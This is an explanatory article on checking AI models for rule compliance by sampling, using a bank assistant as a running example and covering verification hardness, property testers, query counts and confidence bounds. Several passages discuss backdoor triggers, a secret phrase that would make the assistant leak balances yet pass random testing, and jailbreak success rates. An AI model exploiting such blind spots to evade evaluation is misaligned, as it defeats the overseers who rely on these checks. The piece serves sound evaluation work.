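# Approximate compliance checking of AI models: what sampling can establish, what it costs and where it fails

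## Why AI behaviour is checked by sampling instead of proof

Approximate compliance checking tests whether an AI model obeys a rule. A checker runs the model on a sample of inputs, scores each output against the rule, and concludes, with a stated level of confidence, that the model breaks the rule rarely if at all. Engineers who want certainty about a program usually look for a mathematical proof, but a proof is rarely feasible for a large AI model that faces open-ended input. Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, describes what a checker can establish without one.

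A bank might use an AI assistant to handle 10 million written customer conversations a month, with the rule that it must never disclose account data to anyone whose identity the bank has not verified. The rule check is a function that takes an input and the assistant's output and returns yes or no for whether the pair breaks the rule. A query is one run of the assistant on one input, with the output scored by the rule check. The bank would like a proof that no conversation can ever break the rule, but it can realistically get only good evidence that fewer than 1 conversation in 1,000 does.

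### What a proof would have to cover

A claim that a model "never" does something covers every message that anyone could type. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, different messages of 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. A machine that had run a billion queries a second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10²⁶ of them. Most of these messages are gibberish, but people who attack AI systems sometimes type gibberish on purpose, and even ten sensible choices at each position would give 10¹⁰⁰ messages.

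A proof that a sorting routine works reasons from the code and covers all possible lists at once, without sorting each one. An equivalent proof for a neural network would reason from its weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, to a statement about all inputs. Such a proof faces the second obstacle, which appears even in networks small enough to draw by hand.

### Three hidden nodes are enough

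A simple neural network might take a list of 0s and 1s, pass it through one hidden layer of nodes and produce a single output. Each hidden node multiplies the inputs by its weights and adds up the results. It passes on the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise, a function called ReLU. The output node takes a weighted sum of the values it receives, and the network outputs 1 if that sum is positive and 0 if not. In this example, 1 means a violation, so a perfectly compliant network outputs 0 on every input.

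Czumaj and Sohler (2025) prove in *Property Testing of Computational Networks* that deciding whether such a network always outputs 0 is NP-hard, even for a network with only three hidden nodes. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once found. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class, and every known method for solving one takes time that, in the worst case, grows very steeply with the size of the problem.

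The proof encodes an old puzzle in the network's weights: can a given list of whole numbers be split into two groups with equal sums? Call the total W, and assume it is even, since an odd total can't be split equally. The network has one input per number, where a 1 puts that number in the first group, and one extra input that works as a switch. With the switch on, two of the hidden nodes measure how far the first group's share of the total is from one half, and the output node subtracts that gap. The third hidden node adds 1/W. If the split is exactly even, the gap is zero, so the 1/W remains and the network outputs 1. Otherwise, the first group's sum is at least 1 away from half the total, so the gap is at least 1/W and cancels the amount added. With the switch off, the output can never be positive.

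For the numbers 3, 2 and 1, the network outputs 1 when the 3 is alone in the first group, but for 4, 1 and 1 it outputs 0 on every input. A fast way to certify that the network always outputs 0 would therefore give a fast way to solve the splitting puzzle, and through it every other problem in NP. The clipping step makes certification hard. Without it, as Czumaj and Sohler point out, one could multiply the two layers of weights together and look for a positive entry.

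Modern language models are transformers, which are much larger and more intricate networks, and exact verification is even harder for them. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies an idealised transformer that reads a text and either accepts or rejects it. Here, "accept" stands for a violation. Deciding whether the transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, which under standard assumptions means that no algorithm can do it in less than doubly exponential time. This is because a fairly small transformer can keep a counter that runs from 0 to 2 raised to the power 2ᴺ, which for N = 10 is more than 10³⁰⁸. Such a transformer can reject every text up to some enormous length and accept a longer one. A bank that caps the length of a conversation will never receive that text, so this worst case depends partly on unlimited input, but the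 cap still leaves the 10⁴⁷⁰ short messages to check.

### Where no algorithm exists at all

An AI assistant in production usually combines a neural network with tools and stored notes, and it may also write and run code. With unlimited time and memory, such a system can carry out any computation that a general-purpose computer can. Proving how it will behave is then impossible in general, not just too slow.

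Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property is trivial if every program has it or no program does. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) restates and proves the theorem for AI safety in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Suppose a perfect verifier could check any bank assistant against the rule that it must never reveal an account balance to an unverified caller. For any program, one could build an assistant that responds to every unverified caller by running that program to the end and then reading out a balance. This assistant breaks the rule if the program eventually finishes and keeps it if the program runs forever. The verifier could therefore be used to determine which programs finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm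 can do that for all programs. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) concludes that verifying alignment properties over the full input domain is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, in which signals travel one way from input to output, and undecidable for architectures that can run arbitrary programs.

This holds even without code-running tools, provided that inputs can be arbitrarily long. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) shows that a transformer with only two attention layers can count how often each token occurs in a text and test whether those counts satisfy a polynomial equation. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text then means deciding whether the equation has a solution in whole numbers. This is Hilbert's tenth problem, which no algorithm can solve in general.

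### What the hardness results leave open

These results concern the worst case. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses them to argue that nobody will find a general procedure for certifying alignment, but grants that they do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. Even if a theorem shows that verifying networks with three hidden nodes is hard in general, an engineer could still settle many individual cases in an afternoon.

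The undecidability also disappears when the machine is finite, as all real machines are. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, find that the question becomes decidable for transformer encoders that use fixed-width arithmetic, though it remains extremely hard in some cases. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, make the broader point that alignment is decidable for a network that always halts, even if the answer is out of practical reach. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this certifies only one fixed system, and that the certificate lapses when the system modifies itself. A bank that deploys a frozen model can repeat its checks after each update, so this objection matters less to it than the running time of the decision procedure, which could be too long to be useful.

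A more promising approach is to restrict the design. Melo and colleagues propose building systems from a small set of components that provably have the desired property, joined by operations that provably preserve it. Gumbau Mezquita describes shielding, in which a model that engineers cannot fully verify is surrounded by a simple monitor that they can. The bank could put a short conventional program between the assistant and the account database that releases nothing until the customer has logged in. Engineers can prove things about such a program, and a sensible bank would build it in any case. But the proof covers only that program. Someone could still talk the assistant into resetting a password, or the customer's phone could pass to someone else halfway through a conversation.

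Verification tools for feed-forward networks have improved considerably over the past decade, and an annual competition measures their performance. Transformers "remain largely out of reach", according to Bergsträßer and colleagues. The bank can therefore prove some useful things about the systems around its assistant, but it has to accept something weaker than proof for how the assistant itself behaves across everything customers might write.

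### Property testing

A yes-or-no question has no obvious approximate answer. Goldreich (2016), in *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing*, concedes that there is no decisive way to define one, but proposes a natural way, which is to ignore borderline cases. The task is then to distinguish objects that have the property from objects that are far from having it.

An object can be treated as a function that assigns an output to each input. Its distance from a property is the smallest share of inputs on which its output would have to change for it to have the property. If that distance is at most ε, the object is ε-close to the property. Otherwise it is ε-far. Under the bank's rule, each bad reply can be repaired separately by replacing it with a refusal, so the assistant's distance from compliance is the share of inputs on which it discloses something it should not. The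 bank has set the tolerance, ε, at 0.001.

A tester is a randomised procedure that accepts any object with the property and rejects any ε-far object, in each case with high probability. There is no guarantee for objects in between. For example, an assistant that violates the rule on 1 input in 5,000 is not compliant, but it is not 0.001-far from compliance either, so a tester with ε = 0.001 may accept or reject it. Raskhodnikova's lecture slides in *Sublinear Algorithms* label this middle zone "don't care" because the tester can give either answer there, though the bank may still care about the violations.

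"High probability" in the textbook definition means at least 2/3. This threshold is a convention, because running the tester repeatedly and taking the majority verdict shrinks the chance of error exponentially in the number of repetitions. In a compliance check, the error that matters most is passing a model that should fail. The failure probability, δ, is the largest chance of this error that the checker will allow, and the confidence of the check is 1 − δ.

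Testers also differ in which mistakes they can make. One with one-sided error never rejects an object that has the property, so its rejections are conclusive, and in practice it rejects because it has found a violation that it can show. One with two-sided error can wrongly accept or wrongly reject. Some properties can be tested with few samples only if two-sided error is allowed. One example is the property that a string of 0s and 1s contains more 1s than 0s. Goldreich gives a two-sided tester that samples on the order of 1/ε² positions and looks at the average. A one-sided tester has to read about half the string before it can reject, since even after a long run of 0s the unread part could still contain enough 1s for a majority. One-sided error is possible for the bank's rule because the rule forbids every disclosure to an unverified caller. A single such disclosure shows that the assistant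 broke the rule, as long as the rule check has judged that conversation correctly.

### The all-zeros tester

The simplest tester is also the one closest to the bank's problem. It checks whether a long string of 0s and 1s contains only 0s. An exact answer requires reading the whole string, because the last unread position could hold a 1. The approximate version, as Raskhodnikova presents it, reads 2/ε positions picked independently at random, rejects if any of them holds a 1, and accepts otherwise.

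The tester always passes an all-zeros string, so its error is one-sided. A string is ε-far if more than a fraction ε of its positions hold a 1. Each random read of such a string finds a 0 with probability less than 1 − ε. The reads are independent, so the chance that all 2/ε of them find a 0 is less than (1 − ε)^(2/ε). Since 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), where e is about 2.718, this chance is below e^(−2), or about 0.135. The tester therefore rejects an ε-far string at least 86% of the time, which is above the required 2/3.

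In a compliance check, each position in the string stands for one possible input to the assistant, with a 1 wherever the reply would break the rule. The checker never writes out the whole string, and reads a position by running that query. At the bank's tolerance, 2/ε is 2,000 queries, and a stricter δ would require more.

In that calculation, the number of reads depends only on the tolerance and the failure probability, not on the length of the string. A string of a million positions and one of 10⁴⁷⁰ positions need the same number of reads, just as an opinion poll of a large country needs no more respondents than a poll of a small one. Computer scientists call such procedures sublinear because the work they require grows more slowly than the size of the object, and here it does not grow at all. The same relaxation makes the NP-hard problem from earlier easier. Czumaj and Sohler give a tester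 for "always outputs 0" that reads a number of network weights independent of the network's size.

The argument depends on the tester choosing positions at random. If the tester always read the same 2,000 positions, a string with 0s in those places and 1s everywhere else would pass every time. Goldreich proves that any tester for the majority property that makes no random choices must read at least half the string. A fixed and published list of test prompts has the same weakness.

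The bank's test is unlikely to catch isolated violations. If one secret phrase made the assistant recite every balance it could see, the assistant would still be ε-close to compliant for any tolerance the bank could practically test, and it would almost certainly pass. Goldreich lists situations in which approximate answers are still useful. One is when objects close to having the property are nearly as good as objects that have it. The bank should hesitate to assume this, since a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 across 10 million conversations a month means 10,000 disclosures. Another, which plainly applies here, is when inspecting the whole object is infeasible and a partial inspection is the only option.

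Property testing first appeared, before it had that name, in work by Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld on checking whether a program computes the function it should. Rubinfeld and Madhu Sudan then gave the first general formulation. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron (1998) made it a separate field in *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation*. They extended testing to properties of graphs and let the tester measure distance under any probability distribution over inputs instead of counting every input equally. A message customers send daily can therefore count more than one they never send.

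## Stating the claim: the rule, the inputs and the tolerance

A bank that calls its assistant "99.9% compliant" could mean that the assistant passed 999 of 1,000 test prompts, that 99.9% of last month's customers suffered no leak, or that each reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong. One of these can be true while the others are false, so a checker has to choose one before running any queries. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) propose measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population. In the bank's case, the concept is disclosure to an unverified caller, which the rule check has to define. The instances are the units the bank counts, such as replies or whole conversations. The population is the test distribution, from which the checker draws inputs. The amount is the violation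 rate, p, the probability that an input from that distribution leads to a violation. The bank compares p with its tolerance of 1 in 1,000.

### From a written rule to a yes-or-no check

Most conversations are easy to score against the bank's rule, but some are not. For example, an unverified caller might ask about a payment, and the assistant might reply that it can't discuss "your account", which confirms that the caller has one. Another unverified caller might recite a balance and ask whether it is right, and the assistant might say it looks about right. Someone at the bank has to decide whether these replies break the rule, preferably before seeing any results, so that the results don't influence the decision.

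How a rule treats borderline replies can greatly change the measured violation rate. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, 20 times each. A larger model classed 83.1% of the replies as refusals, 10.9% as partial answers and 5.9% as full compliance. The violation rate is 5.9% if only full compliance breaks the rule, and 16.8% if partial answers do too.

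A check can also count responses as violations when the written rule doesn't forbid them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed ten prompts that Chu and colleagues had written to test OpenAI's ban on political activities. A model that complied would clearly break the policy on only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Chu and colleagues had reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but we can infer little from that rate about how often those models broke the policy.

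Experts also disagree about hard cases. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who scored replies to people in distress agreed 71% to 77% of the time. The bank's rule leaves less room for opinion, but it would still help if two employees separately scored the same few hundred conversations and the bank rewrote the definition wherever they differed.

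A one-sided tester rejects after a single violation, so counting every doubtful case as a violation could fail good versions of the assistant. A check that flags the words "your account", for example, would fail every version. The bank could define a violation as a reply that states or confirms a figure, date, name or address from an account to someone who has not passed verification. Whoever applies this definition will sometimes misjudge a conversation, but that is a separate problem from choosing the definition.

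### Replies, conversations or customers

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Although these figures describe users' behaviour and not rule-breaking by the model, they show that counting users instead of messages can make the same conduct look five times as common.

Suppose the bank's assistant gives eight replies in a typical conversation, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disclosing something. If the replies were independent, the chance of at least one disclosure in a conversation would be 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%, which is eight times the tolerance. In practice, violations cluster, because once the assistant has wrongly accepted a caller as verified, it will probably answer the next question too. The rate per conversation would therefore be lower than 0.8%. If we count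 by customer instead, someone who contacts the bank once a month, with a 1 in 1,000 risk each time, faces a risk of about 1.2% over a year.

The conversation is a sensible unit because the bank measures its volume in conversations and because some disclosures depend on what the caller said several turns earlier. With this unit, one disclosure anywhere in a conversation makes the whole conversation a violation, and each query is a complete conversation.

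### Where the inputs come from

The bank cares about the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs that the assistant receives in real use. Logged conversations come closest to it, but they are hard to replay on a new version of the assistant, because a customer's third message responded to the old version's second reply and may make no sense after a different one. The assistant can only break this rule with an unverified caller. If 1 conversation in 20 involves one, then 10,000 disclosures among 10 million conversations is a rate of 0.1% overall and 2% among conversations with unverified callers. A checker who samples only unverified callers should therefore test against 2% to make the same claim.

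A benchmark, a fixed list of test prompts, is easier to run but harder to generalise from. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, separates a model's accuracy on the benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The second estimate is less certain because it has to allow for which questions the benchmark's makers picked. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not on the wider set.

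The model may also have seen the benchmark in training. Talwar (2026) proves in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* that an evaluator who sees only the model's outputs on such a list can evaluate the model accurately essentially only if a few inputs make up most of the distribution. Talwar's example of a suitable case is a transit agency's chatbot. So many passengers ask it the price of a monthly pass that its answer matters even if the answer was memorised. Requests for the bank's opening hours are similar, but attempts to talk the assistant out of its verification procedure are long and varied, so the bank needs fresh samples of those.

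Deliberately hard tests measure compliance in difficult cases. GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's guidelines in 91% of more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, but OpenAI selected these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and warns that the error rate does not represent ordinary traffic. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) treats whether to include adversarial use as a choice that determines what a measurement means. Fraudsters do write to banks, so the bank's population should include some, but it is harder to know how many will write next month because attackers adapt.

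Checkers can also generate prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing a prompt distribution as a short program. One of its programs starts from a graph in which each node is a harmful question and links join questions with related meanings. The program picks a question at random, moves to a linked question and then to a third, and puts all three to the model in one conversation. An external judge scores the replies, and the run passes only if all three are safe. After many runs, Lumos converts the number of passes into a confidence interval, say at 95%, for the true pass probability. The interval is valid only if the runs are independent, so a judge that retained information from earlier conversations would invalidate it.

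The certificate covers only the distribution that the program defines. In another test, Chaudhary and colleagues generated driving scenes in which a right turn was always possible, and asked Qwen2-VL, a model that reads images, whether the car could turn right. From 200 samples in each condition, they certified that the model answers correctly between 78% and 88% of the time in clear weather and between 3% and 10% in heavy rain.

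The bank could write a similar program that picks a pretext, an account detail to ask for and a number of attempts. Its weights would need as much scrutiny as its wording. If the assistant discloses data only to people who claim to be the executor of a dead customer's will, and does so in 10% of those conversations, the measured violation rate will be 0.1% when the program gives this pretext a weight of 1%, and 1% when the weight is 10%. A written program has the advantage that an auditor can read the weights and object to them.

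### Deriving the tolerance

The bank should set its tolerance by how much harm it can accept. The rate to rule out is the largest acceptable number of violations a month divided by the number of conversations a month. The bank's current tolerance of 1 in 1,000 allows 10,000 disclosures a month. If it could accept only 100, it would need a tolerance of 1 in 100,000. For a pilot with 20,000 conversations, 1 in 1,000 would mean 20 disclosures, which a small team could investigate one by one.

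Human performance gives another reference point. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, suggests using human or AI baselines. If the bank's own staff wrongly disclose data in 1 conversation in 2,000, an assistant at the limit of its tolerance would double the number of leaks. Severity also matters, because a leaked address could endanger someone hiding from a violent former partner, while a leaked balance is usually less serious. The bank could give addresses their own rule check and a much stricter tolerance.

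With all four parts fixed, the bank's claim might read: "With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations from last month's traffic would contain a reply that states or confirms a figure, date, name or address from an account to someone who has not passed verification." The bank should also name the version of the assistant and its settings, which control how random its replies are.

### The same rate from different failures

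Language models usually pick each token at random from a set of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one day and a disclosure the next. Each prompt x then has its own violation probability, q(x), and the violation rate p is the average of q(x) over the test distribution. Two very different assistants can have the same average:

| | Concentrated failures | Spread-out failures |
|---|---|---|
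| Violation probability per prompt | 100% on 1 prompt in 1,000, 0% on the rest | 0.1% on every prompt |
| Violation rate, p | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Expected violations in 10 million conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of a disclosure if a caller repeats one random prompt 1,000 times | 0.1% | 63% |
| Remedy | Find the bad prompts, then block them or retrain | Screen every reply, limit repeated attempts |

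A violation is likely on 0.1% of prompts in the first column and on none in the second, although every prompt in the second column carries some risk. The earlier definition of distance from compliance assumed fixed outputs, but Talwar uses a version that also works for random ones. For each prompt, it measures how much probability would have to move to turn one model's outputs into the other's, and then averages over prompts. Making an assistant compliant means moving probability q(x) from disclosures to refusals on each prompt x, so both assistants in the table are at a distance of 0.001.

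Repeated runs of the same prompt can distinguish these assistants, but running each prompt once can't, because a freshly drawn prompt produces a violation with probability 0.001 in both cases. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), is the variance of q(x) between prompts plus the average of q(x)(1 − q(x)) within prompts. The first term is zero when failures are spread evenly, and the second is zero when they are concentrated. NIST applied a related breakdown to two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. Compared with questions about logical fallacies, questions about tables of data produced more consistent results on each question but more variation between questions.

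Real models mix the two patterns. Across the four models Larsen tested, 18% to 28% of prompts received different verdicts in different runs. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, made Llama's verdicts more consistent, but greater consistency doesn't necessarily mean greater safety. Full compliance with harmful requests was least common at the highest temperature, perhaps because the replies became less coherent.

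Some comparisons are also misleading because one attack gets more tries than the other. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack on a Llama 2 model succeeded on 89% of prompts, against 31% for a rival attack. Chouldechova and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that the 89% came from choosing the most promising of 392 replies to each prompt, and the 31% from a single reply. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

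How a checker samples replies affects the result even without repetition. Chaudhary and colleagues tested whether Qwen-3 (4B) would reveal private email addresses under adversarial instructions. With one reply per prompt at the default settings, they put the probability of a safe reply between 94% and 99%. They also used a tool that bounds this probability across all the replies the model could generate, and those bounds averaged 52% to 76%.

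### Rules about one input and rules about several

The bank's disclosure rule is pointwise, meaning a checker can judge each input-output pair on its own. A relational rule concerns how outputs on different inputs compare. For example, the bank might require the assistant to treat callers who give the same verification answers equally, whatever their age. Asking an 80-year-old an extra security question violates this rule if a 30-year-old with the same answers would not have been asked it, so a checker can't identify the violation from the 80-year-old's call alone.

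*TEL'M* (Cybenko, Ackerman and Lintilhac, 2024) calls a property simple if a tester can score responses one at a time and average the scores, and compound if the tester has to compare several responses. A higher-order property needs another tool to score the responses, and that tool needs testing too. *Property Testing AI* (Lintilhac, 2025) extends this taxonomy with data relation and architecture-utility properties, and sorts properties by the methods needed to test them. The classes overlap. For instance, the disclosure rule is simple, but it is also higher-order if a language model does the scoring. Confidence intervals from independent samples are enough for simple properties, but Lintilhac's more complex case studies required other tools, including property testing.

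Ordinary sampling can check some relational rules if the inputs are paired. One Lumos program prompts a model to complete the same sentence about a male and a female engineer, with the same randomly generated instructions before each version, and uses a classifier to determine whether the two replies differ in a biased way. Each pair gives one yes-or-no result, so the sampling unit is the pair. If the model's replies are random, some pairs will differ by chance, so the checker also has to compare repeated runs of the same prompt.

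However, the share of bad pairs and the model's distance from compliance are different measures. If the assistant treats 1 caller in 100 differently from the other 99, about 2% of all pairs show unequal treatment, but changing 1% of the outputs would fix them all.

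## How many queries a check needs

At the bank's tolerance, the all-zeros tester makes 2,000 queries and would pass an assistant with a violation rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 about 14% of the time. The bank can reduce this to under 5% by running 2,995 queries and passing the assistant only if every one is clean. At that violation rate, the chance that n independently drawn conversations are all clean is 0.999ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 2,995. An assistant with a higher violation rate would pass even less often.

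In general, the checker needs (1 − ε)ⁿ to be at most δ. By the same inequality as in the all-zeros tester, it is enough that e^(−nε) ≤ δ, which gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε.

For the bank, ln(20)/0.001 rounds up to 2,996 queries, one more than the true minimum, because e^(−ε) is slightly larger than 1 − ε.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, states the same formula as a theorem about triggers, which are inputs that make an otherwise safe model misbehave. If a share ε of test inputs are triggers, finding the first one takes 1/ε queries on average, or 1,000 at the bank's tolerance. Srivastava also states that detecting a trigger with probability 1 − δ "requires" ln(1/δ)/ε queries, but proves only that this many suffice. For the bank, the formula gives one query more than necessary. If half of all inputs were triggers, it would give 6 queries at 95% confidence,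 when 5 are enough.

The number of queries depends more on tolerance than on confidence, because it grows in proportion to 1/ε but only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the bank's count from 2,995 to 4,603, and 99.9% takes 6,905. A tolerance of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 queries even at 95% confidence.

The number of queries also depends on which conversations the bank samples. Only the 1 conversation in 20 that involves an unverified caller can contain a violation, so the bank can sample just those and test against a violation rate of 2% instead of 1 in 1,000. It then needs 149 queries instead of 2,995, provided the 1 in 20 figure is right. An imperfect rule check increases the number of queries. If it misses one disclosure in five, the bank detects violations at a rate of only 0.8 in 1,000 and needs 3,744 queries from all traffic.

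The formula also assumes independent draws, but test prompts often come in families whose results are correlated. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of queries by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Suppose the bank writes 120 pretexts and rewords each one 25 times. With a correlation of 0.1, its 3,000 prompts carry about as much information as 882 independent ones. Kaur calls this correction a first-order heuristic and recommends modelling the correlation directly. With either method, a bad model is more likely to produce a clean run than the simple formula suggests. Kaur also counts an expert's hundred probes as a single trial if each one builds on the last reply.

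### The rule of three and the Clopper-Pearson bound

A checker can also fix the number of queries and ask which violation rates the result rules out. After n clean queries, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the rate at which a clean run would have had a 5% chance. Because ln(20) is about 3, this bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications, provided there were more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%. For the bank, 500 clean conversations give a bound of 0.6%.

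Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. After 300 conversations without a disclosure, the bank's upper bound on the disclosure rate is 1% even if the assistant would never disclose anything, so a high bound after a run with no disclosures mostly reflects how few conversations were tested.

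When some queries do turn up violations, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound extends the same reasoning. For k violations in n queries, it is the rate p at which a result of k or fewer would have probability δ:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) of C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n queries are violations. With k = 0 this reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ. One violation in 2,995 queries gives a 95% bound of 0.158%, so the bank could no longer claim a rate below 0.1%. To support that claim with one violation it would have needed 4,742 queries, with two 6,294 and with three 7,752.

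The bank should choose the number of queries and of allowed violations before it starts. If it plans for 2,995 queries, sees one violation and then extends the run to 4,742, a bad assistant gets two chances to pass, and the overall failure probability rises above 5%. Sequential tests avoid this problem because they account for repeated looks at the results.

Many textbooks teach the simpler Wald interval, which is the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error. After a clean run, the observed rate and its estimated error are both 0, so the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, as if the bank had proved compliance. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) rejects the Wald interval for this kind of work because it is unreliable near 0 and 1. The paper uses Clopper-Pearson to certify control policies that a customer can query but not inspect, and restarts the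 simulator from a fresh random state before every episode to keep the trials independent. A bank whose assistant keeps notes on customers would have to wipe those notes between queries for the same reason.

The Clopper-Pearson method can also give a lower bound, but this is often useless for rare harms. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) found no harmful outputs in its samples at one temperature setting, so the lower bound was zero. The bounds also jump when a violation appears. The bank's upper bound would fall to 0.1% after 2,994 clean queries, then rise to 0.158% if the next query produced a violation.

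The bound applies only to the unit the checker counted. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The two-sided 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so nobody can calculate the rate per response from the card.

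### What a pass means

A pass at 95% confidence means that the procedure would pass an assistant with a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 or more at most 5% of the time. The probability that an assistant that has passed will comply can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how common bad assistants were to begin with.

Suppose the bank tests 1,000 candidate versions, of which 900 violate the rule in 1 conversation in 1,000 and 100 never do. About 45 of the bad versions pass by luck, along with all 100 good ones, so 31% of the versions that pass are bad. If only 100 of the candidates had been bad, about 5 of them would have passed the same test at the same confidence level, along with all 900 good ones, and only 0.6% of the versions that passed would have been bad.

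A bank that expects most candidates to be bad needs a longer test. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) show in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* that if only a small share α of candidates are perfect and the rest violate at rate ε, getting the average error down to α/10 takes on the order of ln(1/α)/ε queries, because bad candidates that pass by luck must be rarer than good ones. If the bad candidates are the rare ones, on the order of 1/ε queries is enough.

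Kaur expresses the same idea in odds. A clean run divides the odds that the assistant is bad by the ratio of an acceptable assistant's chance of a clean run to a bad assistant's chance. If "acceptable" means perfect, 2,995 clean queries divide the odds by 20. If it means a violation rate of 0.5 in 1,000, the same run divides the odds by only 4.5, because an acceptable assistant would produce it only 22% of the time. Dividing the odds by 10 then takes 4,602 clean queries, and dividing them by 100 takes 9,204. Kaur sets the required factor by comparing the harm from releasing a bad model with the harm from an unnecessary delay. If the first is 100 times as great, and the model is as likely to be bad as acceptable before the check, the evidence should divide the odds by 100.

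Calculating a probability of compliance requires a prior, meaning a distribution of belief about the violation rate before the test. No prior is neutral, and the choice affects the result. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, and after 2,995 clean queries it leaves a 5% probability that the rate is above 1 in 1,000. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight near 0 and 100% and leaves 1.4%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* notes that supposedly uninformative priors can lead to conflicting conclusions, and recommends building the prior from whatever information exists. The bank could use the results of the assistant's last ten versions. A new assistant from a new supplier has no such record, and I expect arguments over its prior to take longer than the testing, which is a good reason to report the procedure's error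 rate instead.

### Why cleverer questions do not lower the count

If nothing is known about where the violations lie, no method of choosing questions can guarantee a result with fewer queries than random sampling. This is true even if a skilled tester reads each reply before choosing the next question.

To see why, suppose someone builds a faulty assistant by marking each possible input with probability ε, independently of the rest. The assistant discloses data on marked inputs and behaves exactly like a compliant assistant on all others. A checker can choose each query in light of earlier replies. But until the first violation, every reply is the one a compliant assistant would have given, so the checker learns nothing about which remaining inputs are marked. Whichever new input the checker picks next, it is marked with probability ε. The chance that m different queries all miss is therefore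 (1 − ε)ᵐ, the same as for random sampling. A checker who must never fail a compliant assistant has to pass any assistant that shows no violations, so the minimum is still 2,995 queries.

This calculation averages over all the ways of marking inputs, so for any procedure at least one faulty assistant passes at least that often. The share of marked inputs could fall slightly below ε by chance, but with 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs the shortfall is negligible, and a slightly higher marking rate removes it. Allowing the checker to fail some compliant assistants barely reduces the number of queries needed. A bank willing to fail 5% of them could run 2,943 queries and reject 5% of clean runs at random, but this would be hard to justify to the supplier and would save only 52 queries.

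Bshouty and Goldreich (2024), in *On properties that are non-trivial to test*, use random marking of this kind to show that testing a wide class of properties needs on the order of 1/ε queries. Fischer (2024), in *A basic lower bound for property testing*, extends the result to every property that some objects have and others are far from having. Fischer takes an object far from the property and the nearest object that has it, then makes a hybrid by changing the second object to match the first in a few of the positions where they differ. The hybrid's distance from the property is exactly the share of positions changed, because if it were smaller, the first object would also be closer to the property than it is. A tester that makes few queries must rarely look at some of the positions where the two objects differ, so it usually accepts a hybrid that was changed only in those positions.

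For an assistant that could in principle break the rule on every input, Fischer's lower bound is 334 queries at ε = 0.001 and the standard success rate of 2/3, while random sampling needs 1,099. Because the bound covers relational rules as well as pointwise ones, knowing a rule's structure can never reduce the number of queries far below 1/ε.

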